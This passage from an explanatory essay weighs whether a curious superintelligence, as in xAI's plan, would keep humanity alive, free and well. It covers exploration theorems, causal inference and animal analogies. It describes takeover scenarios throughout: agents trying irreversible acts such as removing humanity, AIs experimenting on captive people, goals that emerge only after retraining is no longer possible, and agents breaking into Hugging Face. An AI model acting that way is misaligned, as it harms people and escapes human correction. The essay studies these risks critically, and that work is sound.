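| A coin it knows to be fair | 1 bit per toss, forever | None | None |
| Speech in a language it is learning | High, then lower, but never zero | High, then falling towards zero | High, then falling towards zero |

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that their agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. This is encouraging because it suggests that a curious agent needn't destroy a civilization to learn what would happen if it did. They also showed that the agent avoids inescapable traps, but it does so because it could learn nothing more there. Human extinction would be a comparable loss only if the agent had little else to learn about. Nobody can build this ideal agent, since no computer can calculate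 probabilities for all the possible worlds it considers.

### The danger of trying everything

Curiosity can also harm the agent. Schmidhuber remarks that evolution weeded out creatures that were too curious, and Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved a similar result about machines in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). Their theorem concerns a reward-collecting agent that is guaranteed to end up performing as well as possible in any computable environment.

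Suppose an agent has never pressed a certain red button, and everything it has seen so far fits both an environment where the button brings the highest reward forever and one where it destroys the agent. If the agent never presses the button, it will fall short forever in the first environment, which breaks the guarantee, so it has to press it at some point. The same is true of anything else it could try, and a single trial may not be enough, because the button might start working only next year. The agent therefore has to keep experimenting, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that, with probability 1, it will either destroy itself or lose the ability to do much at all.

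The theorem requires the guarantee to cover every computable environment. It also assumes that the agent can never settle into near-maximal reward in the real environment, since it could then stop experimenting. Finally, it assumes that some mistakes are permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, which rules out the problem.

A superintelligence would not need such a guarantee, and a sensible one would leave the button alone if it had good evidence of danger. But an agent that did have to try everything would also have to try irreversible acts that harm others. It would eventually try removing humanity, unless something stopped it first. Too much curiosity can therefore endanger both an AI and humans, which is a problem for a proposal that calls for maximal curiosity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest a more modest agent called Mentee,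 which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions and is guaranteed only to end up doing about as well as the mentor. A human mentor is useful to Mentee, but Mentee asks for help less often as it expects to learn less from it.

### Whether people would stay interesting enough

Schmidhuber's own theory supports the objection that a curious AI would get bored. Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and moved on to other experiments once they found out.

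A defender can reply that people, unlike rats, keep inventing new things to do, so an AI could go on learning from them for a very long time. This is a good answer to the claim that its interest would fall to zero. But if a maximizer learned 10 bits a day from watching humanity and could learn 11 by using the same matter and sunlight for other experiments, it would switch, even though it still found people interesting.

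Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page on their book's website. They say that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives. People may well be more interesting than the rocks on Mars, but the AI would compare them with the most interesting thing it could make.

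Patel asked Musk why an AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that getting rid of humanity would yield only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all identical, and would lose the information associated with humanity. He is right that some of this information is available nowhere else. But as Mowshowitz points out, an AI wouldn't have to build identical robots. If it wanted variety, it could make them all different.

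Musk's answer works best for an AI that values variety but gains less from each new kind of mind it designs. After a million kinds, the AI might gain more from one civilization it hadn't designed than from slightly more room for another kind. None of the formal objectives above has this feature. A bit saved on a song counts the same as a bit saved on a crystal, so an agent with one of those objectives would go wherever it could save the most bits. Somebody would have to add a preference for variety, or for truths about humanity, to the AI's goal.

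### Noise, empty worlds and easy puzzles

Alexander gives examples of how a definition of curiosity could go wrong. An AI might want to know the position and nature of every atom in the solar system, which is easiest if the solar system is empty. It might be curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet, and ban people from having children because children would complicate matters. Or it might seek complexity as information theory defines it, and replace people with random noise. Mowshowitz adds that if an AI wants to know where humanity is going, the easiest answer to find is that humanity is going nowhere.

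These examples mostly involve goals that reward having knowledge rather than gaining it. Suppose an AI knows 600 of the 1,000 facts about the world. If its goal is to know the largest possible share of the facts, it can go from 60% to 100% by destroying everything the other 400 are about. If it is rewarded for each fact it learns, that destruction earns it nothing and removes 400 possible rewards. Compression progress and Orseau's later agent are both based on rewarding learning, and neither gives an AI a reason to seek out noise. Alexander's examples are therefore a strong objection to careless definitions, but not to every definition.

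He also predicts that, for most formal definitions, whatever satisfies the definition best will be something people would find very boring. For compression progress, that might be a machine that prints endless easy puzzles. If each puzzle takes up 1,000 bits until the agent spots the rule behind it, and 50 bits afterwards, the agent earns 950 bits per puzzle and could solve thousands every second. Human civilization would be unlikely to provide compression progress that quickly. Cowsik and colleagues deliberately built something a little like this by rewarding one model for writing programs that another could just about learn to predict.

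Orseau's ideal agent would lose interest in the machine once it knew how the machine worked, but a real AI would still have to work out the puzzles, so it could earn rewards for solving them. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify which truths are worth knowing. People's judgments about this depend heavily on what they care about. Most would rather know why a friend has moved to Lisbon than know the ten-billionth digit of pi. A definition that captured this would have to include much of what people value, and Musk had hoped that curiosity would make it unnecessary to specify those values.

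### Training an AI to be curious

Even with a perfect definition of curiosity, developers can't write a goal directly into an AI. Alexander imagines that they reward it for acting curious and punish it when it doesn't. It uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. An AI whose only goal was to learn where every atom is would have done the same. The two AIs would act differently only once they were powerful enough to empty the solar system, and by then it would be too late to retrain them.

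In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok as evidence of this problem. After xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk described it as "too eager to please and be manipulated". At one point xAI had to instruct it not to look up what Musk or the company had said about controversial topics. The episode shows that asking an AI to be truthful can misfire badly. It is weaker evidence about final goals, because xAI changed a chatbot's instructions rather than training it from the start to be curious.

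Musk answered Patel that "reality is the best verifier". If an AI gets a rocket design wrong, the rocket will blow up, so an AI trained on real engineering has to get the facts right. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. He also noted that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, which didn't make it desirable for them to gain power. Musk thought that many of them were trapped in systems they didn't believe in. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Patel's point that somebody's talent for finding the truth is little evidence of how they will use it.

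Musk's better defence is that every other goal faces the same difficulty. He told Patel that his predictions were "only probabilities" and that trying to build a truth-seeking AI was better than not trying. Alexander agrees that unreliable training is no worse a problem for xAI than for anyone else. Curiosity also has a technical advantage over kindness or fairness, because a computer can estimate compression progress or knowledge gain directly, without human judges who might be fooled. But a precise reward doesn't guarantee that the AI's goal will be what the reward measures.

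Alexander thinks curiosity has practical disadvantages too. Customers already want AIs that follow orders, so developers get plenty of practice at building them before the stakes become high. An AI that reliably followed orders could also be told to be maximally curious, and told to stop if that went badly. If Musk made curiosity the final goal from the start, he would lose that option. He doesn't expect people to stay in control of anything vastly more intelligent than they are, so he may not think he is giving up much. But if he is right, nobody will be able to correct a badly chosen goal later, which makes it riskier to rely on curiosity, whose best-known formal versions give people no special importance.

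## Survival, welfare and freedom of the people kept

"Preserving humanity" can mean at least four things. An AI might have every reason to preserve humanity and still do it in a way that hardly anyone would accept. The fifth premise of the preservation argument denies that this could happen, claiming that to keep humanity as a source of information, the AI would have to keep a whole civilization in a condition its members could accept.

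| What the AI keeps | Survival | Welfare | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored record | Nobody | None | None |
| A small captive population | A few thousand people | As good as the research requires | None |
| A managed civilization | Most people | As good as the AI's purposes require | Whatever the AI allows |
| A free civilization | Most people | Whatever people achieve for themselves | About as much as now |

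Survival alone is therefore not enough. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* counts two outcomes besides extinction as existential risks: a drastic reduction of the population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their future. The captive population would suffer both, and the managed civilization might suffer the second.

Being managed by an AI need not be unpleasant. Elon Musk told Patel that Iain Banks's Culture novels are probably the closest thing to a good future. In those books, vastly intelligent machines run a civilization in which people live much as they please. But those machines are fond of people, while the preservation argument is supposed to work without that fondness.

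### The case for leaving people alone

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* concludes that superintelligences might all adopt a rule like the prime directive in *Star Trek*, which forbids interfering with less advanced civilizations, because interference would contaminate the data.

The essay's argument for leaving humanity alone can be made stronger, because interference can't be undone. An AI that leaves humanity alone for a century can still experiment later, but if it experiments at once, it can never find out what humanity would have done by itself. There is only one human civilization, so the AI couldn't start again with an untouched one. People also behave differently when they know they are being watched, which gives the AI a reason to hide. People who don't know they have a ruler can run their own affairs.

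Field biologists know that their methods can change the behavior of the animals they study. When Jane Goodall studied wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1960s, she attracted them with bananas. She came to think the feeding was making them more aggressive, and cut it back.

If the AI is studying what people do when nobody interferes, this is a good argument for keeping a civilization free, but many useful questions are about other things.

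### What watching cannot show

Suppose the AI watches 1,000 towns. Of these, 400 have both a weekly market and a local newspaper, 400 have neither, 100 have only a market, and 100 have only a newspaper. So 80% of the towns with a market have a newspaper, compared with 20% of the towns without a market.

Markets might lead to newspapers, because traders buy advertisements. Newspapers might lead to markets by publicizing them. Or a main road might bring both, with neither affecting the other. Each explanation can produce these same numbers, so watching a million towns would only make the percentages more precise. Dates would help, since a newspaper can't have caused a market that was there first, but they wouldn't rule out the road as the cause of both.

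An experiment can tell the three apart. The AI sets up markets in some towns chosen at random, founds newspapers in others, and waits.

| True explanation | Towns with a newspaper, where the AI set up a market | Towns with a market, where the AI founded a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Markets cause newspapers | 80% | 50% |
| Newspapers cause markets | 50% | 80% |
| A main road causes both | 50% | 50% |

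Statisticians write P(N | M) for the probability of a newspaper in a town that happens to have a market, and P(N | do(M)) for the probability of one in a town where somebody has set up a market. Here P(N | M) is 80% whichever explanation is true, but P(N | do(M)) is 80% only if markets cause newspapers. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) gives a medical example. Hospital data can show that patients in intensive care are more likely to die, but not whether sending more patients there would raise or lower deaths.

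Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, tested several methods for inferring causal direction from data collected without experiments. They used 100 pairs of variables whose causal direction they thought they knew, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They had also made the task easier by assuming that no hidden third factor affected both variables.

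A superintelligence would do much better, if only because it would know what a weather station is, but that knowledge would come from outside the data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observations alone don't determine the effects of interventions. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that even the joint statistics of rain, wet windscreens and moving wipers can't show that wipers don't cause rain.

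Detailed surveillance may not close the gap between observation and experiment. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) compared the results of 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook with estimates made without the randomization, using over 5,000 facts about each user. For early steps such as viewing a page, the experiments showed a median increase of 29%, while the two observational methods gave 83% and 173%. Gordon and colleagues mostly blame missing data, since Facebook didn't keep full records of how it chose who saw each advertisement. An AI that recorded everything might therefore have got closer to the experimental results.

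*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes a review of medical research which found that well-designed observational studies did not systematically exaggerate effects compared with randomized trials. So the AI could answer some causal questions by observation alone, but it couldn't always tell which answers to trust without checking them by experiment.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their proof covers only decisions that don't themselves alter the environment, but according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), later work extends the result to some decisions that do.

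A paperclip maximizer would need a causal model of human society if it had to deal with people or creatures like them, but the theorem doesn't imply that it needs one. Suppose it studied humanity to prepare for meeting aliens. It could learn from undisturbed people how often societies go to war, but not how a civilization reacts to a threat or an offer from a superintelligence, because these people wouldn't know that one existed.

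In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent only to imitate recordings of an expert, who experimented on systems of five linked variables and then used the results to reach a goal. In the recordings, a particular variable never influenced a certain other one. In new systems where it did, the agent discovered this influence when it could run its own experiments, and it earned close to the maximum reward. Observation alone was not enough in the new systems. Records of human experiments might similarly make an AI an excellent experimenter without answering its new questions.

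Even so, the AI could leave most people alone. With 20 randomly chosen towns, the standard error is at most 11 percentage points, so a difference of 30 points would usually be visible. It would need 18,000 towns, 900 times as many, to see a difference of 1 point as clearly. People also run many trials on themselves, including the 663 at Facebook, and a patient AI could read the results. The remaining questions would be those that people refuse to investigate, such as how a child raised without language would think, and their refusal would not deter an AI indifferent to welfare.

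### What an experimenter might do to people

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander worries about how a curious AI would treat people. He notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely ends well for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. If it found both interesting, it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happened.

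The control group is the most instructive of these possibilities because it follows from ordinary scientific method. An experimenter has as much reason to leave some subjects alone as to interfere with others, and the subjects don't choose their group. Under the clean-data argument, the AI may therefore protect only part of humanity, and only for as long as it needs a group to compare with the rest.

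Alexander also imagines an AI that finds fingerprints fascinating and food culture dull. It therefore grows a trillion fingers in vats and removes people's ability to eat anything but nutrient sludge. The example is a joke, but an information-seeking AI could well be interested in features of humanity that matter little to people.

A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* suggests that suffering would give the AI more to study than contentment, and quotes the opening of *Anna Karenina*, in which happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. On this view, the AI would study contented people while building up its power, then put them in awful but novel situations once it no longer needed them.

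Tolstoy's line is doubtful as a claim about information. Starving people mostly share the same few concerns, while people with food, money and spare time take up beekeeping, found religions and write novels. A better version of the argument is that people avoid awful situations when they can, so an observer sees fewer of them than of pleasant ones and has more left to learn from them. But human history already contains many wars and famines, which leaves an AI less reason to stage another.

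### Chimpanzees, islanders, hens and mice

Defenders and critics of the preservation argument both appeal to how people treat those they have power over. Musk has used chimpanzees to support both positions. He cited their protected areas to Patel as a reassurance, but he had used them as a warning in an earlier interview, reported in Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. He said then that humans, when they became much smarter than other primates, pushed them "into a very small habitat".

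Chimpanzees have reserves but are still endangered, mainly because people clear their forests, hunt them and pass on diseases. Curiosity has helped them somewhat, since field researchers need wild chimpanzees to study, but it also led researchers to keep others in laboratory cages for decades. In 2011, the US Institute of Medicine judged that most biomedical research on chimpanzees had become unnecessary, partly because other methods could replace it. The National Institutes of Health stopped supporting such research in 2015 and moved to retire its animals to sanctuaries. Researchers could have killed the animals once they were no longer useful, so concern for the animals explains the sanctuaries better than curiosity does.

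Goodall's work shows the same difference. When polio spread among the Gombe chimpanzees in 1966, she gave them vaccine hidden in bananas. A purely curious observer with no shortage of chimpanzees would have had a reason to let the epidemic run its course and study it.

The other favourite example is uncontacted peoples, such as the Nicobar islanders whom *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* cites as protected. However, Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by a group that campaigns for their rights, counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries and judges that almost half could be wiped out within ten years. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) adds that Survival expects this if governments and companies fail to act. Logging, mining and other extraction threaten 96%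 of the groups. On Great Nicobar, the Indian government plans a huge industrial port and other development that Survival says could destroy the mostly uncontacted Shompen.

Where these peoples do have protection, it rests on their rights. Survival argues that international law bars outsiders from developing land without the inhabitants' consent, which people who refuse contact can't give. Many of these peoples also protect themselves by leaving traps and warning signs or attacking intruders.

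Curiosity is more often a danger to uncontacted peoples. Survival International lists tourists, would-be adventurers and social media influencers among the growing threats, and even friendly contact can be fatal. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people. In PBS's *Without stronger protections uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*, experts ask the world to see these peoples as fellow citizens of the planet, not as relics of the past. An AI that kept people for study would be treating them roughly as relics.

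People don't keep farm animals out of curiosity. They now kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. Most of those raised for meat die at about six weeks old, although a chicken can live for several years. The commenter on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* who brought up battery hens also mentioned male chicks ground up at birth because they will never lay eggs, and turkeys too heavy to stand. An AI that farmed people in a similar way might breed them to be clever enough to repair it but not to fight it.

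Some of these practices are changing. The European Union has banned barren battery cages, and Germany has banned the routine killing of male chicks. Voters and legislators objected to the killing, and new methods of sexing eggs made it easier to stop. The chicks remained worthless to egg producers, so their usefulness can't explain the ban.

Laboratory animals are the closest comparison, because people keep them for information. Researchers in Great Britain carried out around 2.6 million procedures on living animals in 2024, mostly on mice, fish and rats. Stress alters an animal's hormones, immune system and behaviour, so a researcher who wants reliable results has a reason to house mice decently and handle them gently. This supports the clean-data argument, but the incentive protects animals only from suffering that would spoil the results. Experiments on pain require animals to be in pain,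 and researchers usually kill their animals when any study ends. Ethics committees and licensing laws exist because scientists' interest in good data was not enough to protect animals from other harm.

An AI's motives might be quite unlike those of farmers or scientists, so none of these cases shows what it would do. But they do undermine Musk's chimpanzee example and the essay's islander example, because people protect chimpanzees and the islanders more out of moral concern than curiosity.

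### Usefulness and benevolence

Instrumental value depends on circumstances. The United States had over 20 million horses and mules in about 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, because cars and tractors had replaced them. The animals could still pull a plough as well as ever. People might likewise go on producing information and still lose their protection, either because the AI found a better source or because it had learned what it wanted to know. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI would keep people only if they were the best way for it to achieve something it wants.

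Benevolence means caring about people's welfare for its own sake, so it doesn't end when they stop being useful. Some owners, for example, kept their old horses after buying a tractor. Since agents tend to protect their final goals, a benevolent AI would also try to stay benevolent. An AI that values people only as a means doesn't have this reason to keep them useful, and will replace them if that serves its goal better.

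Even a benevolent AI might not protect both people's welfare and their freedom. If it cared about people only slightly, it might put something else first. If it cared about them strongly, it might manage their lives for their own good, which would secure their welfare but reduce their freedom.

A defender of the preservation argument can reply that people get on well with others who don't love them. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. If people were dependably useful to an AI, they might live with it on similar terms.

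Katja Grace gives this reply some support in *We Don't Trade With Ants*. She thinks ants could do a lot of useful work for people, such as cleaning places too small for people to reach, and that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. People could communicate with an AI, so they might have much better prospects than ants. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* is partly an answer to Grace's piece.

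Communication is necessary for trade, but it doesn't guarantee decent treatment. Enslaved people could talk to their owners and their labour was valuable, but the owners took it by force because they had the law and armed men on their side. Adam Smith's baker does better because he can refuse to sell and the law punishes customers who take bread without paying.

Trade would protect people from a superintelligence only if what they supplied remained worth more to it than what it gave up by keeping them, and only if they could withhold it. Information is harder to withhold than bread, because an AI can copy files and watch people without permission, just as the agents that broke into Hugging Face took records. Honest opinions and original ideas are harder to take by force, but decent treatment would still have to produce better results than coercion. This question is raised in another comment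 on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, about people who are enslaved rather than free. Freedom might produce better results from inventors, but not from people whom the AI only wanted to observe.

Finally, the AI would have to lose something if it broke the agreement. It might at first, while it still depended on people for electricity and computer chips. Once it no longer did, people would need another way to enforce the agreement, such as a rival AI that took their side, and the AI's need for information doesn't give them one.
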